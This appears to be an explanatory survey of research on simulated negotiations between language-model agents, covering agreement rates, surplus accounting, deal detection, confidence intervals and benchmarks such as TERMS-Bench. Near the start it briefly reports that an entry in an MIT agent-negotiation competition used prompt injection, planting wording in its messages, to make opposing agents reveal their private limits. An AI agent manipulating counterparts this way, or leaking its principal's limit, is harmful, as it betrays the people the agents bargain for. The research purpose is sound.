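# Simulated negotiation between language model agents: how often they reach agreement, and what that shows

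## The parts of a simulated negotiation

A simulated negotiation is an experiment in which language models bargain with one another over several exchanges. One model may play a seller and another a buyer, or half a dozen may play the parties to a larger deal. The researcher records whether they reach agreement and on what terms. Many studies report an agreement rate, the share of complete negotiations that end in a deal. This rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a deal can leave one side worse off than no deal, and two agents that accept any offer will reach agreement every time.

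Companies now use such software on real contracts. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that around 20% of Walmart's 100,000-plus suppliers had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring people to negotiate with all of them would have cost more than it brought in, so Walmart had a chatbot negotiate with the human suppliers. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale on binding contracts, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a July trade-press report from PYMNTS. Using software on both sides of a negotiation is newer. *Project Deal* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a December 2025 trial in which agents running on its Claude models bargained for 69 of its employees and closed 186 trades in real belongings, worth just over $4,000. No employee approved a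 deal before the agents made it.

### The agent and its prompt

In this research, an agent is a language model with a role, some private information and a goal. The researcher's program sends the model a prompt each time its turn comes. The prompt assigns the role, such as buyer or seller, and a private limit, such as the lowest price a seller may accept. It also states the rules and includes the transcript so far, because the model has no other record of the negotiation.

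*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) prints one of these prompts in full. It lists the legal moves, which are to accept, to reject and propose something else, or to wait. It also contains a limit on the number of proposals, a warning that the game ends as soon as either player accepts, the agent's resources and goal, and a note that more resources are always better. An optional personality, such as an instruction to beg, can be added at the end. The model must also restate its name, resources and goal at the top of every reply, because the researchers found that models otherwise made up resources and goals that weren't in the prompt.

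In an experiment, the researcher sets the private limit, but a real principal (the person or organisation an agent bargains for) may never have worked one out. Anthropic had Claude interview each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell and at what prices. It turned the answers into prompts, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

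The limit is also only text, so the agent can reveal it. PYMNTS describes a competition organised by researchers at MIT, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, in which one strong entry used prompt injection to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions. It planted wording in its messages that the other model treated as an instruction.

### One round, from offer to answer

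Suppose a seller needs at least 80 for an item and a buyer can pay up to 100. The program sends the seller's prompt to the first model, which replies in labelled parts: private reasoning, a message, an answer to the last offer if there was one, and a new offer. The program removes the reasoning and sends the rest to the second model, along with the buyer's prompt. In the first round, the seller asks for 120, remarking on the item's excellent condition, and the buyer offers 85. In the second, the seller asks for 105 and the buyer offers 90. In the third, the seller asks for 95 and the buyer accepts. The program then records the price and closes the episode, which is one complete negotiation from opening to deal or no deal.

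An episode can also end without a deal, because one side quits or the rounds run out. Protocols differ in how much they restrict the parties' moves. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each move consists of a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price and a message. An agent cannot accept before it has seen an offer, and it cannot take back a concession. Its counterpart is a programmed simulator whose hidden limit and habits the researchers know, so they can trace a bad result to the agent.

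Most designs combine structured offers, such as a price in a fixed field, with free-text messages, and terms agreed in the messages can be missing from the formal offer. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a setup in which people chat freely about second-hand goods and then enter a formal offer for the other side to accept or reject. In its sample dialogue, a buyer and a seller settle on $225 for a television with free delivery, but the formal offer that follows includes only the price. Project Deal had no fixed protocol, so the agents had to make their offers and close their deals in ordinary sentences.

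Whether agents can talk or only exchange numeric offers affects how they divide the gains. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) restricted agents to numeric offers. This raised the buyer's share of the gains from 41.9% to 51.3% in negotiations between copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but shifted the gains towards the seller with Google's mid-tier and flagship Gemini models. So a result from a numbers-only simulation may not hold once the agents can talk, and the direction of the error depends on the model.

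### What there is to gain, and who gets it

Suppose a dealer has a standing offer to buy the seller's item for 80. That offer is the seller's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and it sets the seller's reservation price, the worst price a party should accept. The buyer can get the same item in a shop for 100, so the buyer's reservation price is 100. Any price from 80 to 100 leaves both at least as well off as no deal, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. An episode is feasible if it has such a zone.

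The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates over no deal, here 100 − 80 = 20. At a price of 95, the seller gains 95 − 80 = 15 and the buyer gains 100 − 95 = 5, so the seller gets three quarters of the surplus. At 82, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 18. The surplus is 20 in both cases because the price only determines how the parties split it. An agreement rate counts both deals the same, although a principal could tell the difference.

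A deal at 105 is a false agreement, a deal that at least one party should have refused. The seller gains 25 and the buyer loses 5, so the joint gain is still 20. Detecting the error therefore requires checking each party's gain separately.

Zhang and colleagues write the same accounting as *u*(buyer) = *r*(buyer) − *p* and *u*(seller) = *p* − *r*(seller), where *p* is the price and *r* a party's reservation price. Both values are zero if the talks fail, and a zone of possible agreement exists when *r*(buyer) is at least *r*(seller). The agents in their simulation have no dealer or shop to go to instead; the prompt just gives the reservation price. This is convenient, but it means the agents don't have to work out what their alternative is worth, as human negotiators do.

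A reservation price is easy to confuse with a budget or a target. In the price game of Bianchi and colleagues, the buyer holds 100 units of an invented currency, the ZUP, but values the object at 60, so it can afford to pay 70 but would lose by doing so. In the bargaining game of He and colleagues, both players see the listing price, and the buyer also gets a private target price of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing. For the television, the listing price was $275 and the target was $192. When they train a model by reward, the buyer scores 1 at the target, the seller scores 1 at the listing price, and both score 0 halfway between, at $233.50. The $225 deal is then worth about 0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no surplus in the ordinary sense. A deal is worthwhile because failing to agree scores −1, and that penalty in effect creates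 a zone of possible agreement from $192 to $275.

### More issues and more parties

When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the seller in the running example can also offer delivery, which costs the seller 5 and is worth 12 to the buyer. The surplus grows from 20 to 27. At a price of 101 with delivery, the seller gains 101 − 80 − 5 = 16 and the buyer gains 100 + 12 − 101 = 11, both more than at 95 without delivery. To find such a trade, each side has to learn what the other cares about, but each has some reason to hide its own preferences.

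*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) uses a small task in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items that add up to 10, and at least some items are worth something to both, so they cannot both get everything they want. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a car purchase with ten terms, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. Its agents could identify the other side's priorities with over 70% accuracy when they had explicit information about them, but they seemed to lack the separate skill of using that knowledge to get a better deal. Sellers gave away preferred models, colours and interiors while the final price moved by less than $1,000, and when the sellers knew the buyer's priorities, failed deals rose from 13% to 22%.

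With more than two parties, as in the six-party game that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024, the researcher also has to decide whose consent makes a deal, for example whether a four-to-two split counts as an agreement.

### What "multi-round" means

Many papers describe their negotiations as multi-round, and the word has two meanings. Liang and Xu count rounds inside a single negotiation. Their agents bargained over a supply contract and took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Each further round multiplies the value of the deal by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a surplus of 20 agreed in the third round is worth only 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2. In their study, such delay lost 21 to 34% of the best attainable surplus.

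Elsewhere, "round" means a whole negotiation, which the same agents play repeatedly, perhaps with coaching or notes in between. The 2024 paper by Bianchi and colleagues uses both senses. Its description of the games allows "8 rounds of interaction", while its prompt includes the line "This is the last round of trading", meaning that no further game will follow. It is clearer to use "round" for one exchange of offers and "episode" for the whole negotiation. Ten rounds in one episode give an agent time to make concessions, whereas ten episodes against the same counterpart let it learn from earlier ones and possibly give it a reputation to protect.

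### From dialogue systems to NegotiationArena

The field began with data from people. Lewis and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech, paid crowd workers to produce 5,808 negotiations over the books, hats and balls, and trained neural networks to imitate them. These networks compromised too readily, so the researchers let a network practise against a fixed copy and had it simulate the rest of the conversation before choosing each reply. The strongest version reached agreement with the imitation model in 94.4% of dialogues but with human players in only 57.2%, against 80.1% for pairs of people. Even in this early work, the agreement rate depended heavily on the counterpart. A year later He and colleagues at Stanford separated strategy from wording. One component chose a move such as "propose 150" and another found a sentence to express it, which avoided the ungrammatical or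 repetitive language that reward training had produced in earlier systems. Large language models then made it possible to write a prompt instead of doing special training. In 2023 Fu and colleagues set two models to haggle over a balloon while a third gave advice, and in 2024 Bianchi and colleagues released NegotiationArena, an open-source platform.

NegotiationArena has three games. In the first, two agents trade resources that each holds in different amounts. The second is a longer version of the ultimatum game, in which one player has $100 and must agree on a split with the other or lose it all. The third is a price negotiation over an object that costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. The researchers ran 60 negotiations for every ordered pair among GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1.

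Most pairs in the price game settled below the midpoint of 50. With GPT-4 as the buyer, the average price was 41, which leaves the seller 1 of the 20 units of surplus. Prices were low partly because GPT-3.5 misread its goal in 20% of its price games as selling at exactly 40, its own cost. A sale at that price counts as an agreement but earns the seller nothing.

Some of GPT-4's behaviour suggests that it steers towards the middle whether or not that makes sense. GPT-4 buyers given a valuation about ten times the seller's cost answered the opening price with a higher one 41% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. How well GPT-4 did also depended on the measure. A GPT-4 player told to be sly and insulting won 82% of the ultimatum games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about 49, much the same as without the instructions, because more of its negotiations ended with no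 deal and no payoff.

Bianchi and colleagues also reversed the price game, with an object worth 60 to the seller and only 40 to the buyer. Any sale loses the two parties 20 in total, so there is no zone of possible agreement and the right outcome is no deal. Sales still went through, at prices above the buyer's 40. Newer models are far better at refusing losing deals, though the weaker ones still accept some. In Liang and Xu's 9,840 negotiations, the overall agreement rate was 98.9%. The cheapest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the flagships in none.

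## How an agreement is detected and counted

An agreement rate is the number of deals divided by the number of episodes counted. Researchers decide what qualifies as a deal and which episodes to include, and either choice can change the rate by tens of percentage points even if the agents behave the same way.

### Finding a deal in free text

Detection is hardest when agents make deals in ordinary sentences, and the simplest method is to search for a fixed word. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods. The study's program searched for the word ACCEPT on its own line and for a split phrased in "units of A". When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, played both sides, the program found a deal in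 27 of 30 episodes (90%).

The researchers then read the other three transcripts. In one, an agent called a split "the agreed-upon allocation" but never used the keyword. In another, an agent wrote ACCEPT on the same line as the split. In the third, a confused agent made a new proposal and accepted it in the same message. Counting the first two as deals gives 29 of 30, or about 97%.

An earlier run with a buggier program had produced a rate of 70%. The study compares free conversation with a structured protocol, in which agents send offers in a fixed machine-readable format. The structured agents reached a deal in all 30 episodes, so the correction reduces their advantage from 30 points to about 3, which is one episode. Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because Albayaydh and Zhao read only the episodes that the program had marked as failures. This check could only raise the rate, and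 it would have missed any episodes wrongly counted as agreements among the other 27.

A keyword also doesn't show that the two sides have the same deal in mind. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) end an episode early when both agents publicly write a set agreement phrase. They point out that both agents can write the phrase while their offers are still far apart, or can want the same terms while one of them never writes it. So they also check each agent's private notes, and record a "soft" agreement if both sets of notes favour the same acceptable offer and a "hard" agreement if both agents also use the phrase. Hard agreements depend heavily on how well a model follows instructions, and nobody could enforce a soft agreement that exists only in private notes.

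Researchers can have another language model read the dialogue instead of searching it for a phrase. Liang and Xu do this only to find the terms of a deal. Their agents accept by setting an action field, which ends the episode, and GPT-4o-mini then extracts the quantity and total payment from the conversation. To check its output, the researchers gave 300 negotiations to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different company. The two models agreed on whether there was a deal in all 300 cases, and on the quantity in all 276 deals. They differed on the payment once, because an agent had put the price per unit in the field for the total.

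A search of the full data found four such contracts, all from agents running GPT-4o-mini. The researchers rescaled them, which changed the overall division of the surplus by at most 0.2 points. Without rescaling, this reading error makes it look as though the seller sold the whole order for the price of one unit. Two models can also misread a dialogue in the same way, so a match between their readings is weaker evidence than the accept field.

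### Accept actions and votes

An explicit accept action makes it clear that an agent said yes, but can leave some doubt about what it agreed to, as when the formal offer for the television left out the free delivery. Albayaydh and Zhao's structured format partly solves this problem by requiring every accept message to name the offer it accepts.

The researcher must also decide what to do with a reply that the program cannot read. TERMS-Bench, the test suite that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, can accept an offer on the agent's behalf in such cases, which can create a deal the agent did not choose. Other studies treat an unreadable reply as a refusal, which can prevent a deal the agent meant to accept. These rules affect weak models most because they break the format more often.

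When more than two agents negotiate, a vote can decide whether they have agreed. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiate, one of which secretly wants the talks to fail. In each round, one agent proposes a complete package and the other four vote without seeing one another's votes. The proposer counts as a yes, and the first package with four of the five votes becomes the deal. This count accurately reflects how the agents voted, but an agent can vote for a package that is worse for it than no deal.

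A stricter voting rule brings the format problem back. In another task, Albayaydh and Zhao required three agents to agree on an identical assignment of five jobs within six rounds, and only one of 24 episodes succeeded. They had not saved the transcripts, so they could only infer from their code why the other 23 failed.

In some studies, the agents don't vote on the final deal. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, reran the six-party game of Abdelnabi and colleagues with ten models. The lead negotiator agent proposes the final package, and the program counts a yes from every party whose private score for the package reaches that party's minimum. The package passes if at least five of the six parties are counted as yes, including the two with a veto.

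Under this rule no party can vote for a package below its own minimum, although agents using GPT-4o Mini proposed packages below their own minimum in 11% of rounds. The rule also prevents a party from holding out for something better, since the program counts the party as a yes as soon as the package reaches its minimum. As García and colleagues note, the other five agents can influence the result only by persuading the lead negotiator. So an inferred vote shows whether the lead negotiator found an acceptable package, which is easier than getting five agents to accept one.

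The result also depends on when the researchers check. García and colleagues report that GPT-4o Mini's final package passed in 80% of runs, but in every run a package that would have passed came up at some point. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures are 30% and 90%.

The last method applies a fixed rule to the agents' final moves. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) simulates talks about regulations in which the parties have no numerical payoffs. It labels each run by how many of the last ten turns are concessions or statements of support, and by which parties made them. Anyone can reproduce these labels, and a separate implementation matched all 495. But a "compromise" label doesn't show which terms, if any, the parties accepted, and parties whose proposals have converged still count as disagreeing if they keep making counter-offers.

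Unreadable turns count as opposition under this rule. In one batch, a provider outage made every turn an error. The rule would have labelled all 15 runs in each condition as ending without agreement, which was also the typical result for models that worked. Andric discarded that batch and tested the remaining results by recoding every faulty turn as a concession to see how many labels would change. Any study that treats errors as refusals could run the same test.

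### Five rates and how they fit together

Once there is a list of deals, the next decision is what to divide by. In TERMS-Bench each agent plays 1,800 episodes against a programmed counterpart. In 600 of them the seller's reservation price is above the buyer's, so no deal is possible. With these two kinds of episode, it is possible to calculate five different rates:

- The agreement rate, as before, covers all episodes.
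- The agreement rate on feasible episodes is the share of feasible episodes that end in a deal. The ideal is 100%.
- The false agreement rate is the share of infeasible episodes that end in a deal. The ideal is zero.
- Surplus efficiency is the average share of the surplus that the agent under study wins, over all feasible episodes. An episode without a deal counts as zero.
- Surplus given agreement is the same average over only those feasible episodes that end in a deal.

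In the earlier example, with a surplus of 20, a buyer who pays 95 gets a share of 0.25 and one who pays 105 gets −0.25. The second deal raises the agreement rate and lowers surplus efficiency. It is a false agreement, but the TERMS-Bench false agreement rate excludes it because the episode was feasible.

The measures are connected. Let *N* be the number of feasible episodes, *D* the number of those that end in a deal, and *S* the sum of the agent's shares. Episodes without a deal add nothing to *S*, so it makes no difference whether the sum runs over all *N* episodes or only over the *D* deals. Surplus efficiency is therefore *S*/*N* and surplus given agreement is *S*/*D*. Multiplying and dividing by *D* gives

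*S*/*N* = (*D*/*N*) × (*S*/*D*),

so surplus efficiency equals the agreement rate on feasible episodes times surplus given agreement. The published results bear this out. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from ByteDance, has an agreement rate of 0.999 and a surplus given agreement of 0.523. The product is 0.522, which is the surplus efficiency that Zhang and colleagues report. For Claude Opus 4.6 the product is 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694, which also matches. Doubao closes slightly more deals, but Claude ends up with a third more surplus.

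Albayaydh and Zhao, and Liang and Xu, use "efficiency" differently, to mean the parties' joint gain as a share of the largest possible joint gain. When price is the only issue, that figure is 100% for every deal in a feasible episode, however lopsided. It becomes informative when there is more than one issue. In the task with goods A and B, splitting each good evenly gives the two agents a combined 300 units of value, while giving each agent all of its preferred good gives 400, so an even split is 75% efficient.

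The overall agreement rate is a poor summary. Suppose, for example, that a test has 100 episodes and no deal is possible in 25 of them.

| Invented agent | Deals in 75 feasible episodes | Deals in 25 infeasible episodes | Agreement rate | Rate on feasible episodes | False agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 75 | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect judgement | 75 | 0 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
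| Poor judgement | 50 | 25 | 75% | 67% | 100% |

The agent that accepts everything gets the highest agreement rate. The agents with perfect and poor judgement have the same rate as each other, although the one with poor judgement rejects a third of the good deals and accepts all the bad ones. If a test contains only feasible episodes, the agent that accepts everything and the agent with perfect judgement look identical.

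The false agreement rate is easiest to interpret when only one side can make the mistake. When two language models negotiate with each other, either could be responsible for a bad deal. The programmed counterpart in TERMS-Bench never goes beyond its own limit, so any deal in an infeasible episode must violate the limit of the agent under study. Twelve of the 13 models made no false agreements in the 600 infeasible episodes, and the other made one.

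### Deals below a party's own alternative

Sarker and colleagues checked each party's gain in negotiations where agents vote. They reported each model's agreement rate and its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted a package worth less to it than its BATNA. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had an agreement rate of 99.5% and an invalid agreement rate of 67.8%. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had rates of 47.0% and 0.0%.

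The paper doesn't state what the second figure is a percentage of, but it must be the deals reached. Each model played 200 episodes, so any share of all the episodes would be a multiple of 0.5%. Three of the invalid rates, 67.8%, 45.9% and 14.7%, are not, but they match 135 of 199 deals, 61 of 133 and 28 of 191. This makes it possible to work out how many valid deals each model reached.

| Model | Deals in 200 episodes | Invalid deals | Valid deals |
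|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 199 (99.5%) | 135 | 64 (32.0%) |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 191 (95.5%) | 28 | 163 (81.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 189 (94.5%) | 1 | 188 (94.0%) |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 133 (66.5%) | 61 | 72 (36.0%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 94 (47.0%) | 0 | 94 (47.0%) |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 83 (41.5%) | 0 | 83 (41.5%) |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning goes from first place to last. Subtracting one percentage from the other, as if both were shares of all episodes, gives 31.7% for this model, which is nearly right because almost all of its episodes ended in a deal. The same subtraction for Grok without reasoning gives 20.6%, but the correct figure is 36.0%.

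Each scenario has 1,024 possible packages, of which on average only about nine satisfy all four parties that want a deal. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok agreed more often, largely by accepting packages that did not satisfy all four. This lowered payoffs. Averaged over all episodes, the parties that wanted a deal gained 4.8 points above their BATNAs with GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning, and 8.6 points with Gemini, which closed fewer than half as many deals.

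### Averages over successful episodes

An episode that ends without a deal has no price or division of the surplus to average, but leaving it out rewards an agent for walking away from anything difficult. Suppose two more invented sellers each have 100 feasible episodes. The first barely moves from its opening price and closes 20 deals, each giving it 95% of the surplus. The second closes 95 deals at 60%. The first seller scores higher on surplus given agreement, 0.95 to 0.60, but its surplus efficiency over all 100 episodes is 0.19, compared with 0.57 for the second.

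The same thing happens in real results, to a lesser degree. In TERMS-Bench, GLM-5.1 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on surplus given agreement (0.721 to 0.699) but behind on surplus efficiency (0.686 to 0.694) because it closes fewer deals. In the data of Sarker and colleagues, dividing the average gain by the agreement rate gives nearly the same result for Gemini-2.5-Flash (18.2 points per deal) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (18.5), but DeepSeek closes twice as many deals and so gains about twice as much overall.

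Average negotiation length also depends on whether failed episodes are counted. In one condition, Grok took an average of 10.6 rounds to reach a deal. Including failed episodes, most of which run to the 15-round limit, raised the average to 12.6. A method that makes the slowest deals fail can therefore appear to speed up negotiation if only successful episodes are counted.

Averaging over all episodes has a drawback too, because it counts any deal the program misses as zero. In Albayaydh and Zhao's 30 free-text episodes, average joint efficiency was 0.753 over the detected deals and 0.678 over all episodes, but the second figure includes two missed deals. If those two were as efficient as the average detected deal, the correct value would be about 0.73. The researchers couldn't calculate it exactly because their logs didn't record the agents' valuations in each episode.

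Some sessions are left out of the calculation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests models that run an online business for a simulated year and negotiate with suppliers of their choice. Agreement is almost universal in the sessions that a model finishes with honest suppliers, so the headline measure is the surplus in sessions that end in agreement. Abandoned sessions aren't counted in any rate and carry no penalty, so the benchmark reports their number separately. It measures fraud by the share of money that a model spends on scams, because a rate per session would favour a model that never contacted any suppliers.

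Crashed runs also need a counting rule. García and colleagues attempted ten runs with each model. One run crashed for Llama 3.1 8B, and its reported rates of 44% and 11% fit four and one of the remaining nine. Six runs crashed for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and its reported rate of 30% fits only three out of all ten, since no number of successes in four runs gives 30%. The paper lists the two models side by side, but it apparently includes crashed runs in the total for Qwen and excludes them for Llama. On completed runs alone, Qwen's rate would be 75%.

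### How many episodes are enough

Ten runs per model is also very few. García and colleagues report that GPT-4o Mini reached agreement in 80% of its runs, or 8 out of 10. If the true rate were 60%, 8 or more agreements in 10 runs would still be quite common. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time.

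The best-known formula takes the observed rate *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of episodes. For 8 out of 10 this gives a range from 55% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval, which Andric uses, works better for small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. Llama 3.3 70B reached a deal in 7 of 10 runs, which gives an interval of 40% to 89%. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so these results are very weak evidence about which model is better. A researcher would need about 290 episodes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 80% and 70%.

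Results near 0% or 100% are more informative. If none of 15 runs ends in agreement, the true failure rate is probably at least 80%. Andric compares conditions that almost always fail with conditions that almost always succeed, and doesn't base claims on small differences. A model that makes no false agreements in TERMS-Bench's 600 infeasible episodes could still make them in up to about 0.6% of such episodes. At that rate, a company running 100,000 such negotiations would sign about 600 bad contracts.

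These formulas assume that the episodes are independent. In the study by Sarker and colleagues, the same five agents play 20 episodes in a row, and in some conditions they carry trust scores from one episode to the next, so an early misjudgement can affect the rest of the series. The researchers therefore calculate one agreement rate for each of ten series and derive the interval from the spread of those rates. For one Gemini condition this gives 53% plus or minus 11.6 points, compared with 6.9 points if the 200 episodes were treated as independent.

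TERMS-Bench tests every model on the same episodes, which makes comparisons more precise because no model gets easier opponents or wider bargaining zones by luck. It runs each episode only once per model, with the randomness in the model's replies set to zero. Its intervals therefore reflect variation between episodes, but not how much a model's results would vary if it negotiated the same episode several times at the settings companies normally use.

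## Two-party bargaining over price

Recent models almost always agree on a price when a deal is possible. Of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues ran through TERMS-Bench, 12 reached agreement in 95.1% to 99.9% of feasible episodes. The exception, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, did so in 52.2%. Liang and Xu found agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations in their main experiment on supply contracts. Agreement rates this high no longer distinguish recent models, but the models still differ in how much of the surplus they win, how long they take, and whether their deals are worth making.

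### A counterpart with a hidden type

TERMS-Bench replaces the second model with a program. At the start of each episode, the program draws a hidden type consisting of a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent under study sees only the program's prices and messages and has to infer its type from them.

The type governs how the counterpart bargains. Suppose it is a seller with a reservation price of 80 that last asked for 120. It computes a concession rate λ between 0 and 1, which rises with its urgency and is higher for a conciliatory stance than for an aggressive one. Its next price is

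*p*(next) = *p*(last) − λ × (*p*(last) − *r*) + noise,

where *r* is its reservation price. With λ = 0.25 it gives up a quarter of the remaining 40 and asks for about 110. The program never lets the price fall below *r* or rise above the last offer. The counterpart may accept any offer within its limit, and the chance that it does so rises as the offer improves and the deadline approaches. Only after the program has fixed the decision and the price does a language model, GPT-5.2, put them into a sentence.

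The 1,800 episodes per model cover six kinds of counterpart. Four combine two settings: whether the counterpart reacts to the agent's recent moves or mostly follows its hidden type, and whether its wording hints at its stance or reveals nothing. A fifth has noisy prices and weak hints, and a sixth bargains hard. Each model buys in half of the episodes and sells in the other half. Zhang and colleagues also ran three simple rules on the same episodes. Each rule ignores the messages and, with every offer, moves its price a fixed fraction of the way from its last price to its limit.

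| Negotiator | Agreement rate on feasible episodes | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| Rule conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| Rule conceding 10% per offer | 94.5% | 0.290 |
| Rule conceding 1% per offer | 92.2% | 0.273 |
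| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |

The 30% rule closes as many deals as the best model, and even the 1% rule, which hardly changes its offer, closes 92.2%. These rates are high partly because the counterpart can walk away only after a grace period, and only if the agent's latest offer is worse for it than no deal. A human seller might well walk away from a low offer that would still have been profitable, so every negotiator in the table would probably close fewer deals with human sellers.

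They do differ in surplus efficiency, the average share of the surplus that the agent wins. Every model except GPT-4o-mini beats the best rule, and Claude Opus 4.6 wins almost twice as much as that rule. Because the researchers know exactly how the program behaves, they could compute a near-optimal policy by working backwards from the last round. The two best models won about 77% as much as that policy. The policy is a benchmark only for this simulator and would not be the best way to bargain with a person.

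### Words and beliefs

All 13 models did worse when the wording reflected the counterpart's hidden stance, although an agent that read the hints well should have done better. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and the confidence interval excluded zero for nine of the 13 models. According to Zhang and colleagues, warm wording led agents to concede too much, and pressing wording made their play brittle. The wording never alters the price that the program has already chosen, so an agent that ignored the messages would have avoided this loss. The effect is modest compared with the gap of 0.17 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao.

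Agents also had to report their beliefs about the counterpart's type during the talks. For every frontier model, the error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, mainly because the models misjudged the counterpart's stance. More accurate beliefs did not go with better results. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but ranked ninth on surplus.

To test whether poor beliefs caused the lost surplus, the researchers replayed the same episodes in two further versions. In one, the program gave the agent the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to each possible type after seeing the same prices and messages. In the other, it told the agent the actual type. The researchers then measured how much of the gap to the near-optimal policy each version closed.

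Giving the models the correct probabilities for the other side's type closed 1% of the gap to the near-optimal policy for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with them. Revealing the actual type closed a further 53% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 82% for Grok 4.20. It took Claude Opus 4.7 past the near-optimal policy, which is possible because that policy is an approximation. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even then, so its problem is acting on what it knows. The stronger models can act on a known type, so either the prices and messages contain too little evidence to identify it, or these models handle a known fact better than a list of probabilities. Either way, a firm cannot expect much from adding a component that only estimates the other side's position, since no real component could reveal the type outright.

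Each model also kept a recognisable style across all six kinds of counterpart. Some opened high and held firm, some opened high and then conceded, and some accepted early. How a model divided a surplus was separate from how well it kept to its own reservation price. GLM-5.1 opened with strong demands when a deal was possible, but sometimes made offers beyond its reservation price when no deal was possible. Doubao conceded quickly when a deal was possible and held firm when it wasn't.

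These differences held up when the researchers replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon. The ranking of the eleven models they retested was almost the same (rank correlation 0.90). The loss from readable wording shrank for all eleven, perhaps because the agents could use the product's usual price as a reference point.

In a further test, the agent acted as a merchant who resells what it buys, with handling costs and fixed overheads. Over 192 identical scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best simple rule earned $48,776. Claude missed 29% of the attainable profit, compared with 50% for the rule and 80% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the scenarios and lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed.

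### A supply contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu had two language models bargain with each other and compared the results with the predictions of bargaining theory. They tested nine models: a flagship, a middle and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the simulation, a producer sells to a retailer, and both know that a unit costs 30 to make and retails at 60. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40), while the producer considers the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

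A unit that sells earns 30 and a unit that doesn't sell loses 30, so the retailer's best order is the average demand. Demand has a standard deviation of 10. If it follows a bell curve, an order of 80 leads to average sales of about 76 units. Those sales bring in 4,561 and the 80 units cost 2,400 to make, which leaves a surplus of about 2,161. With low demand, the same calculation gives 961.

The theoretical benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing its play at any point and each draws the correct conclusions from the other's moves. Negotiators who play this way settle quickly because they can calculate in advance what waiting would bring. The reasoning is clearest if the producer knows the demand too, as in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model.

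Let δ(B) and δ(S) be the discount factors of the buyer and the seller, which shrink the value of a deal with each further round. Let *x* be the share that the buyer keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share that the seller keeps when it proposes. A buyer who wants an immediate yes must offer exactly what the seller could get by refusing and proposing next round, so 1 − *x* = δ(S) × *y*. By the same argument, 1 − *y* = δ(B) × *x*. Solving the two equations gives

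*x* = (1 − δ(S)) / (1 − δ(B) × δ(S)).

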